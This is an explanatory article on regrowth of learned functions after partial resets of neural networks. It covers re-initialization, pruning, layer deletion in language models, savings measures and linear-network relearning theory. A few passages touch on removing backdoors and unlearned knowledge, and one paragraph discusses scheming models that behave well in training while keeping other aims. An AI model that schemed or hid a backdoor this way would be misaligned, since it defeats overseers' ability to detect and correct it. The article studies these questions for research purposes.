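# Regrowth of learned functions after partial resets of a neural network

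## What a partial reset is and how regrowth is measured

A partial reset replaces or degrades some of a trained neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers do this to find out which parts of the network a skill depends on, to make an old network easier to train on new data, or to remove something the network should not have learned, such as a hidden behavior or dangerous knowledge. In most of these uses, they then retrain the network because the reset also damaged useful functions. Retraining can also bring back what the reset removed, which is called regrowth. It is hard to tell whether a regrown function came from the weights that survived the reset or from the retraining data.

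### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear operation to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Small networks have thousands of weights, and large language models have billions. Before training, a program sets the weights by sampling them at random from a chosen probability distribution, a step called initialization.

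Training then changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It also computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training data is an epoch.

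The gradient reflects only the examples in the batch, so training does not directly correct a behavior that those examples never bring out. The result of training also depends on the starting weights, so the weights that a partial reset leaves in place can affect what later training produces and how quickly.

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) number checkpoints by epoch, so checkpoint-0 holds the random weights from before training and the last checkpoint holds the final weights. Some resets return weights to earlier values, which requires a checkpoint containing those values.

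### Kinds of partial reset

Resets differ in which weights they change and in what they put there instead.

| Reset | Weights that change | New value | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-initialization | One layer | Their own values from before training | All other layers |
| Re-randomization | One layer | A fresh random draw from the initial distribution | All other layers |
| Rewinding | A layer, or all connections left after pruning | Their values at an earlier checkpoint | What the network had learned by that checkpoint, and the pattern of connections |
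| Shrink-and-perturb | All | The old value times a factor below 1, plus small random noise | A weaker, noisier version of every weight |
| Mixing with noise | All | A blend of the old value and a random one | More or less of every weight, depending on the blend |
| Last-layer reset | The final layer or layers | Fresh random values | The earlier layers |
| Idle-unit reset | Weights into and out of units that contribute little | Usually random going in, zero going out | The active units |
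| Neuron pruning | Weights of selected neurons | Zero | All other neurons |
| Layer transplant | A block of layers | The weights of another trained network | The remaining layers |

Pruning here means deleting connections or neurons. It is often combined with rewinding. *Reproducibility Study* (2021) describes the combined procedure as training a network for N steps, pruning it, restoring the surviving connections to their values at step K, and training for the remaining N − K steps.

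A partial reset can change every weight by moving the network part of the way from its old weights to new random ones. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) defines shrink-and-perturb as θ ← λθ + p, where θ is a weight, λ the shrinking factor and p a small random number. At λ = 1 training continues from the old weights, and at λ = 0 nothing of them is left. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule to mix a language model with noise. It sets the new weights to (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a random initialization, β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 to 1. When α and β are both 1, the result is an entirely new random network.

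### Three reasons a function may be present afterwards

Suppose someone resets part of a network that can read handwritten digits, retrains it, and finds that it reads digits. This result has three possible explanations, with very different implications for anyone who hoped to remove the skill.

*The function never depended on the reset weights.* Zhang and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 256 units, followed by an output layer, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then restored one layer at a time to its values from before training and tested the network without retraining it. Resetting the first layer ruined the network's accuracy, while resetting any later layer did little harm. (The next section covers these critical and robust layers.) An experimenter who reset a later layer and tested the network only after retraining could have reported a recovery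 that never happened. One extra test, immediately after the reset, prevents this mistake. The result of that test depends on the replacement values: when the researchers used fresh random values instead of the original ones, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they reset.

The surviving weights may help the function return in one of two ways. The reset may have broken the last step of a computation whose earlier steps are intact, so retraining has little to repair. Or the surviving weights may hold a version of the function that is too weak to show in the outputs but strong enough to speed up retraining.

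The network may have relearned the function from the retraining data. If those data contain labelled digits, any network of that design will learn to read digits from them, whatever its earlier training, so the ability can return even if the reset removed it completely.

### The from-scratch control

Testing right after the reset identifies functions that never depended on the reset weights, since these are still present. If a function is missing after the reset and returns with retraining, the surviving weights may have guided its return, or the retraining data alone may have taught it again. A from-scratch control can distinguish these cases. It is a freshly initialized network of the same design, given the same retraining with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. If the control acquires the function as fast as the reset network, the data are enough to explain the return. If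 the reset network acquires it sooner, the surviving weights helped.

Without this control, researchers can wrongly credit recovery to the inherited weights. People who pruned networks commonly fine-tuned them afterwards (trained them further at a low learning rate) because they assumed the inherited weights were worth keeping. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) cites a 2019 finding by Liu and colleagues that, for many pruning techniques, fine-tuning the pruned network performed no better than training that same network from scratch for as many epochs. In those cases, the network did recover after pruning, but the inherited weights did not improve its final performance.

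### Savings

The size of a head start has an old measure. Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who published the first rigorous experiments on memory in 1885, memorized lists of nonsense syllables and later timed how long he took to relearn them. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives his formula as Q = (L − L_t)/L, where L is the time the list took at first and L_t the time it took again after a delay t. For a reset network the corresponding quantity is

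S = 1 − (steps after reset) / (steps from scratch),

with both counts running until the network reaches the same level of performance. If the reset network needs 200 steps and the from-scratch control 1,000, then S = 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8: the surviving weights spared 80% of the training. S = 1 means that the function was there before retraining began. S = 0 means no head start. S can also fall below zero, when a long-trained network has suffered plasticity loss (a decline in the ability to learn new things) and learns more slowly than a new one.

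This measure differs from Ebbinghaus's in its denominator. He compared relearning with his own first learning, because a person can't be restarted from scratch as a network can. A network's first training can sometimes serve as the baseline, but only if it used the same data and settings as the retraining, which it often did not.

S also depends on the performance target the experimenter sets. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026), the advantage of a language model that had once known a fact peaked near the second relearning update and had almost vanished by the sixteenth, so a demanding target could have hidden it. The learning rate matters too, so Lee and colleagues retrain at several rates and keep the fastest relearning they find. Other researchers fix the training budget in advance. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) describes a probe that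 trains a copy of the model on the forgotten data for five epochs, using one optimizer setting throughout. Such a probe cannot distinguish a function that would return in the sixth epoch from one that would take fifty. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) objects to measuring relearning time because it gives little insight into how the learning proceeds. That seems right, and it is a good reason to publish the whole learning curve alongside S.

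### Choosing the control

A positive S measured against a fresh network shows that the surviving weights helped, but they may not have held the lost function, because a trained network also has general skills that speed up learning almost anything related.

An experiment on speech recognition shows the difference. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained networks on German and then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children adopted abroad who lose their first language. The networks reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than networks that began with French. By the formula above, that gives S = 0.3 for a language they had never been trained on. If the gradual rise in learning rate at the start of training continued across the switch, it accounts for part of the 30%. Accuracy in German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% that the output layers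 reached on shuffled audio.

When the researchers later retrained these German-French networks on German, the networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks trained only on French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English and then French. General practice with a second language cannot explain that saving, because both groups had it. To find the source of the head start, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the German-French and French-only networks. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process raw sound. This is direct evidence that the head start came from surviving weights, although in this experiment later training, rather than a reset, had removed the German.

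Zhou applies the same reasoning to single facts. He trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on invented facts, such as the element that belongs to an imaginary "Myrorak". For each fact, one copy of the model learned the true statement, another was trained on the same names and answers in other combinations, and a third learned a wrong answer. Training on a stream of new facts then partly erased the old ones. When the copies were next trained on the true fact, those that had learned it before improved faster than those that had only seen the words, while those that had learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage. The effect was small, about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four updates that a never-seen fact required, and it was measured in one model over three training runs. Because the forgetting was incomplete, the copies that had known the fact started ahead, so Zhou's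 main measure is how much each copy gained from its own starting point.

Studies of unlearning (training meant to remove a chosen capability or body of knowledge) usually use a network trained on everything except the material to be forgotten as the control. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, call this the gold model, and Lee and colleagues call it the oracle. Chundawat and colleagues' Anamnesis Index is the time the unlearned model takes to relearn the material divided by the time the gold model takes to learn it. This is 1 − S with the gold model in place of the fresh network. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2024), an index near 1 indicates effective unlearning and a much lower one indicates leftover information. *CovarNav* (2023) adds that an index well above 1 is also a bad sign, because the procedure may have changed the weights so much that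 anyone could detect it.

The gold model is the better control for a large model with many general skills, but it requires a full training run. For a small network, training a fresh network takes less compute, and the comparison shows more broadly whether the old weights helped at all.

### When savings are near zero

An S near zero suggests that the reset removed the function, provided the retraining exercised it. The function may be present again after retraining, because both networks may have learned it quickly from the data.

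S gives very little information about a function that the retraining never tests. Suppose a network has learned English and Korean, and someone resets part of it and retrains it on English alone. The number of steps it needs to recover its English gives no information about its Korean. To measure that, the experimenter has to train both networks on Korean and compare them, which requires knowing to look for Korean. Some functions also return without practice, during training on something else (spontaneous recovery; see the section on linear networks).

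Retraining can leave a function in the weights even when it tests that function. Lee and colleagues trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. As a control, they gave a randomly initialized network the same imitation training. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the control learned about as slowly as the oracle. This showed that the old weights still held some Korean ability that the model's outputs had not revealed.

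Regrowth is hard to measure for unwanted dispositions such as scheming, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. A scheming model already produces the outputs that training rewards, so retraining on ordinary tasks may neither reward nor punish the disposition. After a partial reset, the disposition might be gone or might remain in weights that the reset missed, and the model's scores on those tasks could be the same either way. Measuring its savings would require examples of scheming to retrain on, and anyone who could reliably produce those would already have solved much of the detection problem. Experimenters can instead plant a substitute, such as a backdoor (a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger), so that they know exactly what to test for.

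## Resetting one layer at a time: critical and robust layers

A regrowth experiment starts by resetting layers that the function depends on, so the experimenter first has to identify them. Zhang and colleagues introduced the basic test of re-initializing one layer and measuring performance before any retraining. They saved a checkpoint after each of 100 epochs, so they could also rewind a layer to its state at any of those epochs. They called a layer "critical" if performance collapsed and "ambient" if performance barely changed. They replaced "ambient" with "robust" in the 2022 journal version.

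### Which layers are critical

In the small digit-reading network described earlier, only the first layer was critical. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values during training and found no clear relation to robustness. Width mattered more, since the layers after the first became more robust as they made the layers of such networks wider. The effect was weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes that is harder to learn than MNIST. Apparently a wide first layer can learn everything an easy task requires, and the later layers then only pass on random combinations of its outputs.

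The larger networks in the study are convolutional, which means each layer applies the same small filters across the image. VGG networks stack these layers in a simple sequence. On CIFAR10 they had more critical layers than the digit network, but the critical layers were again near the input, and the later layers were robust.

ResNets group their layers into residual blocks. Each block computes a learned function f of its input x and outputs x + f(x). The path that carries x past f is called a skip connection. Critical blocks appeared throughout the ResNets, typically at the start of a stage, where the image representation changes size and x cannot pass through unchanged.

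The table gives error rates in percent for three ResNets, each named for its number of layers. The last two columns are for networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with most blocks frozen or missing.

| Data | Network | Intact | One block re-initialized (average) | Blocks frozen at initial values | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
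| CIFAR10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Re-initializing one block of ResNet50 raised its error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 34.74% to 38.54% on average. In ResNet152, which is three times as deep, the error rose only from 31.74% to 32.42%. These averages leave out the first block of every stage, so they describe the blocks most likely to be robust. The effect varied widely among ResNet50's blocks, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points, more than the average increase. Zhang and colleagues set no threshold between robust and critical layers because they found the contrast too sharp to need one. That is reasonable for the digit network, but some blocks of ResNet50 evidently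 lay in between.

In some ResNet50 networks trained with batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's outputs, resetting many layers to their values from before training hurt performance less than resetting them to their values after one epoch. Zhang and colleagues suspect that early training makes large changes which the network later rebalances. Rewinding a layer to just before the network learned an unwanted behavior may therefore do more damage than resetting it to its initial values.

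### Measuring criticality

In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) reset single convolutions inside the blocks of a ResNet18 instead of whole blocks. Most could be reset to their initial values with little effect on training error, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. They saw a similar pattern when they changed the initialization scheme and the training algorithm.

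They also moved weights only part of the way back. If θ⁰ stands for the initial weights of one convolution and θᶠ for its final weights, they replaced θᶠ with (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ and lowered α from 1 to 0. The error rose steadily along the way. At each point they added random noise of size σ to find out how exact the weights had to be. Their measure of criticality combines the two tests:

μ = min α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

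Here ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖ is how far training moved the weights. The minimum runs over all pairs of α and σ between 0 and 1 that keep the average training error within a chosen limit. A convolution scores low if its weights can move most of the way back to their initial values (small α) and tolerate a lot of noise there (large σ). Chatterji and colleagues added up the scores of all the parts of a network, and the total ranked different designs by their performance on new data better than earlier measures did.

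Simpler measurements did not distinguish critical convolutions from robust ones. The distance between initial and final weights looked similar for both, as did the spectrum of the weights, which describes how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Zhang and colleagues did find a weak link between distance and criticality in some deeper networks, but not all. Comparing weights before and after training is therefore a poor way to choose which layer to reset, and the experimenter has to reset a layer and run the network to find out whether it is critical.

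### Original values and fresh ones

Most people who reset part of a network don't have its original starting weights or don't use them. They usually draw new random values instead, whether they are resetting late layers repeatedly during training or resetting a classifier's output layer to remove a backdoor (later sections cover both). The choice between original and new values determined the outcome in the digit network, where new values in any layer reduced accuracy to chance, even though neither set contains anything learned.

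The likely reason is that training adapts the surrounding layers to one particular set of random values. A layer with random weights W⁰ scrambles its input the same way every time, so training can fit the next layer's weights to the scrambled signals. If training changes W⁰ only in ways that matter little, restoring W⁰ gives the next layer almost the same signals as before the reset. A fresh draw scrambles the input differently, so the next layer's weights no longer fit the signals it receives.

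Residual blocks often survive both kinds of reset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in these blocks. When a block's learned contribution f(x) is small compared with its input x, replacing f(x) with another small random contribution changes x + f(x) very little. They also tested a network with four stages of four residual blocks each, all with plain skip connections. At each prediction they replaced one randomly chosen block per stage, or four of the sixteen, with one with random weights. Accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 90.08% to 88.24%. The output layer of a ResNet, which has no skip connection, survived re-initialization but not re-randomization.

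Using re-initialization to identify robust layers can therefore lead us to badly underestimate the damage from a fresh draw. That damage is also weak evidence that the layer had learned anything. The later layers of the digit network could do without everything they had learned, so the fresh values caused damage by breaking the match between neighboring layers. Retraining may restore that match quickly, because the other layers keep everything they learned.

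### Resetting several layers at once

Layers that are robust when reset individually may not be robust when reset together. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit network with five layers of 256 units and an output layer. At this width, every layer after the first was robust on its own, but performance broke down when they reset all of these layers together. Resetting every other layer did much less harm, so about half of the layers could return to their initial values at once. ResNet18 still performed fairly well when the researchers reset all blocks except the first in each stage. The deeper ResNets did not, but they too did better when the researchers reset alternate blocks.

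There are two plausible explanations. Small errors from each reset layer may build up as the signal passes through the network, or several layers may share a function, so that any one of them can be reset with little harm as long as the others remain intact. In the second case, a robust layer may well hold part of the function, but resetting layers one at a time would not reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well a network performs when most of its blocks never learn. They froze all blocks except the first in each stage at their initial values and trained everything else. On ImageNet, ResNet50 reached an error of 44.36%, about ten points worse than the fully trained network. ResNet152 came within about four points of its normal error. These increases in error were much smaller than those caused by jointly resetting blocks in a normally trained network. The remaining layers could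 largely make up for the random blocks, provided that they trained with those blocks in place.

A joint reset that ruins a network may therefore have only a temporary effect, because the other layers can learn the task without much help from the reset ones. However, the frozen networks were trained from scratch on the full training data, so their scores show what the other layers can learn and are only weak evidence of what those layers had already learned in the normal network.

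Removing the blocks helps show whether random blocks are useful. The three ResNets differ only in their number of removable blocks, so all three shrink to the same small network and have the same error rate in the last column. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, removing the blocks gave a lower error than freezing them, so the random blocks hurt performance. In the two deeper networks, the random blocks reduced the error from 41.50% to about 36%.

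### A robust layer may still be in use

A robust layer can still do something in the network. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) reported an example in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained networks to move simulated robot arms to a target by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Each network had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one moment to the next. In nearly all of the networks, this layer was robust to re-initialization, which suggested that training its connections had been largely unnecessary.

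The researchers then left the weights alone and held the layer's memory constant at its average value. This lowered the success rate of networks trained in surroundings that changed color and texture at every step. One such network, which controlled a robot arm called Fetch using only camera images, reached the target 98.3% of the time normally and 65.8% of the time with its memory held constant. When the network also received the positions of the arm's joints, the rate fell from 99.7% to 83.8%. Fetch networks trained in unchanging surroundings lost only about one percentage point.

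The networks trained in changing surroundings evidently relied on a memory whose connections had hardly needed training. Their other layers had learned to use it, much as the layers of the digit network learned to use a random scramble. So a robust layer may have learned little in training, and the function may still depend on that layer.

### Memorized labels that return

A network may also store information across so many layers that no single layer is essential to it. To test this, Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), and trained image classifiers until the classifiers reproduced these labels almost perfectly. A network can't learn from the other images that one particular frog is labeled a truck, so it has to memorize the label.

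Some researchers had concluded that networks memorize mislabelled examples in their last few layers. Maini and colleagues rewound layers one at a time and found that the last layers mattered little for the false labels. The networks predicted the false label for fewer than 20% of these examples until epoch 30, yet rewinding an individual layer to a checkpoint from before then did not erase the memorized labels. The layers that mattered were at different depths in different architectures, and they were largely the same layers that mattered for correctly labelled images.

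The researchers then added retraining. They reset one layer of a small ResNet to its initial values, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network ended with nearly 100% accuracy on the false labels, although the retraining had not included those examples. A control trained from scratch on the same images would call the frog a frog, so the false label must have come from the frozen layers. If the reset had disrupted the false labels at first, their return was spontaneous recovery, since it happened without retraining on them.

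Maini and colleagues found the same with unusual but correctly labelled images. When they retrained a layer on typical images alone, accuracy on the unusual ones rose to 100%. This is weaker evidence about memory, because a network can learn something about unusual images from typical ones.

The experiment is conclusive only when the network recovers the false labels. After one layer of a network trained on MNIST was reset, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. Maini and colleagues warn that such a failure does not prove the reset layer had held the memory, because retraining can settle on any of several solutions. The frozen layers' weights did not change after the peak, so those layers presumably still held the information and the retrained layer had stopped using it.

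If a layer is reset to remove an unwanted disposition, the disposition may return even when the retraining data contain no example of it. If it does not return, the other layers may still hold most of what is needed to produce it.

Maini and colleagues had more success with individual neurons. They searched for the neurons (or whole filters, in convolutional layers) that mattered most to one image and switched them off until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers, so resetting one layer would miss most of them and damage much else.

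The researchers also found a way to confine memorization to chosen neurons, but it had to be set up before training. They reserved some neurons for individual examples and activated them only when those examples came up. Switching off the reserved neurons after training on CIFAR10 cut accuracy on the false labels from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the other training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly on images that were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the dataset.

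### Deleting layers from language models

A large language model consists of dozens of similar layers, each of which adds its result f(x) to its input x, as a residual block does. Deleting a layer is like setting f(x) to zero. Unlike a reset, deletion leaves no layer to retrain, so any lost ability that returns must do so in the remaining layers.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted runs of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They chose the run whose output differed least from its input, which was usually deep in the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, the Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until about half of their layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 35% of the layers from Mistral 7B, 25%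 from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models.

These figures include the effect of a short round of further training, called healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text. When the researchers chose which layers to delete by similarity, healing improved the MMLU scores only modestly. When they simply deleted the deepest layers except the last, the scores fell rapidly toward chance, and healing then raised them to about the level of the similarity method. Gromov and colleagues infer that healing repairs the junction where the deleted layers used to be and gives the model no new knowledge.

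Their results on heavier deletion support this. Once a model had lost so many layers that its MMLU score was at chance, healing restored much of its ability to predict the next word but left the MMLU score at chance. The web text was evidently not enough to teach a badly damaged model the answers. So where models recovered the answers, the surviving layers probably already held them. Training a new model from scratch on the same text would settle the question, but it would be very unlikely to learn to answer MMLU questions from so little text.

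Whether the deep layers count as robust depends on the test. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell with any amount of layer deletion. To check whether the model was failing because it had to write long answers, Gromov and colleagues had it write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Those scores were about as robust to deletion as they had been without the written reasoning. They concluded that the deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

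Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion about written answers. They deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer choices, only the first few layers were critical. When the model had to generate its answer, many middle and deep layers were also needed. On GSM8K, deleting one particular layer could lower Qwen3-8B's score by more than 50 percentage points. The two studies used different models and procedures, which may explain the disagreement over MMLU. In both, however, layers that look dispensable on one test turn out to be necessary on another. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that never brings out an unwanted behavior can't show which layers the behavior depends on.

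In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) traced part of the loss to specific skills. They gave models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so that a model could not go wrong partway through a long solution. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially. Deleting layer 23 of a Qwen model sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in the code it wrote. The models' summaries suffered much less.

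Retraining only partly restored the skills lost when layers were deleted. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the Llama model's layers, then trained it on answers written by the intact model. It regained about 90% of its original performance on tests with fixed answer options, but only 63.4% on tasks that required generating text. They then trained all the weights of the pruned models directly on the GSM8K training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% intact, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% intact.

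Much longer retraining may not close the gap. Minitron's developers deleted half the layers of a Llama model and then trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further healing by Shrestha and colleagues, Minitron scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score of their comparison model. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, since Minitron's developers used different methods, and do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

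It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from losing what the deleted layers had learned, because a model with a quarter fewer layers might do worse at arithmetic however long it trained. Resetting the same layers instead of deleting them, with the same retraining, could separate the two causes. The reset layers could learn again, so the model would probably recover more of its arithmetic ability than in the deletion experiments.

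## Relearning after damage in linear networks

The false labels in Maini and colleagues' experiment returned during retraining that left them out. Researchers had seen such spontaneous recovery in small networks in the 1980s. They later proved that in linear networks, the simplest kind, whether to expect it depends on the type of damage. Relearning some of the lost material tends to restore the rest if random noise has disturbed the weights, but tends to make the rest worse if the weights have shrunk toward zero.

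### Early experiments

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described the effect in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986). A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. They trained one to match 20 written words with their meanings. After damaging the network, they retrained it on 18 of the words, and its performance on the other two also improved. The words' spellings were unrelated to their meanings, so the network could not have learned the other two from the 18.

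The effect is weaker in some other networks. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* is an informal reproduction in which a coding agent trained a small feedforward network on a similar task. The agent permanently set half of the weights to zero and retrained the rest on 18 of 20 words. Over 30 runs, the average share of correct output digits for the other two words rose only from 80.5% to 82.5%. Individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. When the agent retrained for four times as long, accuracy on those two words fell by an average of 5 points. They did not recover when the words' meanings shared no features.

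Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found strong recovery even among unrelated items. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings until it produced the second string of each pair perfectly from the first. Training it on five new pairs then damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the error on the other 50 at first fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten old pairs.

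They calculated how large this transfer should be in a network with no hidden units. If the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, a small training step on one association improves another, on average, a quarter as much as a step on that other association would. If 50 associations are retrained, one that was left out therefore gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of improvement, where one unit is the gain from a step on the association itself. A retrained association gains one unit from its own step and a quarter from each of the other 49, or 13.25 in all. The association left out thus improves 0.94 times as much as a retrained one. With only ten retrained associations, the ratio is 0.77.

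The transfer is this large because strings of zeros and ones overlap a lot. If the inputs also include −1 and average zero, the transfer between two associations is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. In both cases, the calculation applies only to the start of retraining, and the transfer fades as retraining continues.

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) found that recovery depends on where the damage is. He wanted to explain why some patients with reading disorders improve on words they have not practised while others do not. One patient practised 12 of 24 words containing "-ough", and the number of unpractised words he could read rose from one to seven. Plaut used a network that converted the spellings of 40 words into patterns of meaning. A second group of connections, the clean-up pathway, then corrected small errors in those patterns. He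 cut connections in one of two places until the network read only about 20% of the words correctly, then retrained it on half of the words.

When he cut half of the connections leading from the clean-up units, the network read 68% of the unpractised words correctly after retraining. When he cut 30% of the connections next to the letter inputs, retraining did not improve its reading of the unpractised words at all. It also needed over 40 passes through the data to exceed 90% correct on the practised words, compared with fewer than 20 after the clean-up damage.

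Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a weight change that repairs one word also helps others. Words with similar spellings have unrelated meanings, so repairs near the input do not carry over to other words. In a second simulation, practising words with unusual meanings helped the other words more than practising typical ones did. Practising typical words even made the network worse at unpractised words with unusual meanings.

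In all of these experiments, the researchers retrained the network on some of the original material. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether learning something entirely new could have the same effect. They trained a network of the same size as Hinton and Plaut's on 100 random pairs, then disturbed its weights, either by training it on five new pairs or by adding random noise. They then trained it on five more new pairs and tested it on the original 100.

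After one pass of this unrelated training, performance on the original pairs had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs when earlier training had caused the damage, and in 65.3% when noise had. The proportion fell below half after the fifth pass in networks damaged by training, but stayed above half for all 50 passes in those damaged by noise. These figures do not measure how much performance improved, and all the runs started from the same trained network.

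Harvey and Stone explain the result geometrically. They treat the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. Damage moves it away from the old solution, and new training moves it toward a new solution unrelated to the old one. In a space with many dimensions, two independent directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the point usually moves a little closer to the old solution at first as it heads toward the new one.

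By this argument, recovery should be almost certain in a network with thousands of weights, but the observed rate was 63–65%. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their simplifying assumptions, one of which is that training moves the weights in a straight line toward a single solution.

### Why relearning one set restores another

Relearning after damage can be calculated exactly in a linear network, which has no nonlinear operation. A linear network with one output multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, so its output is x·w, where x is the list of inputs and w is the list of n weights. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) studied such a network learning two sets of associations, A1 and A2, containing n1 and n2 input-target pairs. They assumed that n1 + n2 is no larger than n, so some setting of the weights, w0, gives every target exactly.

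Damage then moves the weights from w0 to w0 + v. Suppose the input values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and v is independent of the inputs. The output for an input x is wrong by x·v, so the average squared error per association is ‖v‖², the squared length of v.

Next, the network relearns A2 by gradient descent. For squared error, the gradient is a weighted sum of A2's input vectors, so training can only move the weights along the directions that those vectors span. It helps to split v into two parts:

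v = v∥ + v⊥

Here v∥ lies within the span of A2's inputs, and v⊥ is perpendicular to all of them. This means x·v⊥ = 0 for any input x in A2, so all of the error on A2 comes from v∥. Relearning removes v∥ completely and leaves v⊥ unchanged, so the weights end at w0 + v⊥. This is the projection of the damaged weights onto the set of solutions for A2, which is the nearest point at which the network gets all of A2 right.

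The average error on A1 is now ‖v⊥‖² per association. It was ‖v‖² before, so it has fallen by ‖v∥‖², although the network never practised A1. If v is isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared length is on average spread evenly over all n dimensions. A2's inputs span n2 of them, so

expected recovery per association in A1 = (n2/n) · ‖v‖²

Relearning A2 therefore recovers, on average, a fraction n2/n of the performance lost on A1. Stone and Jupp call this free-lunch learning. It requires only that the same weights once solved both A1 and A2, which need not resemble each other.

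For a network with 100 weights that relearns 50 associations, the fraction is 50/100, so relearning restores half of the lost performance on the other associations. Stone and Jupp ran 1,000 simulations of this case and found that, on average, about half of the loss was recovered. They also proved that recovery is more likely than not in any single case, and that its probability approaches 1 as n grows, if n1 and n2 grow in proportion to n.

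If a network with 1,000 weights has learned 100 associations and relearns 90 of them, it recovers only 90/1,000, or 9%, of what it lost on the other ten. A network with 100 weights would recover 90%. The larger network has 900 more weights than it needs, and most of the noise lies in directions that relearning doesn't change. By this calculation, retraining on a small amount of data should recover very little in a network with many spare weights, as long as the damage is spread evenly over all the weights.

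That condition does not hold in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, which may be why retraining on ten associations was enough. Their network had about 2,000 weights, but the damage came from training on just five new pairs, so it was probably concentrated in a few directions. Inputs made of zeros and ones also share a direction, and retraining on any of them can make corrections along it.

### Weights that decay toward zero

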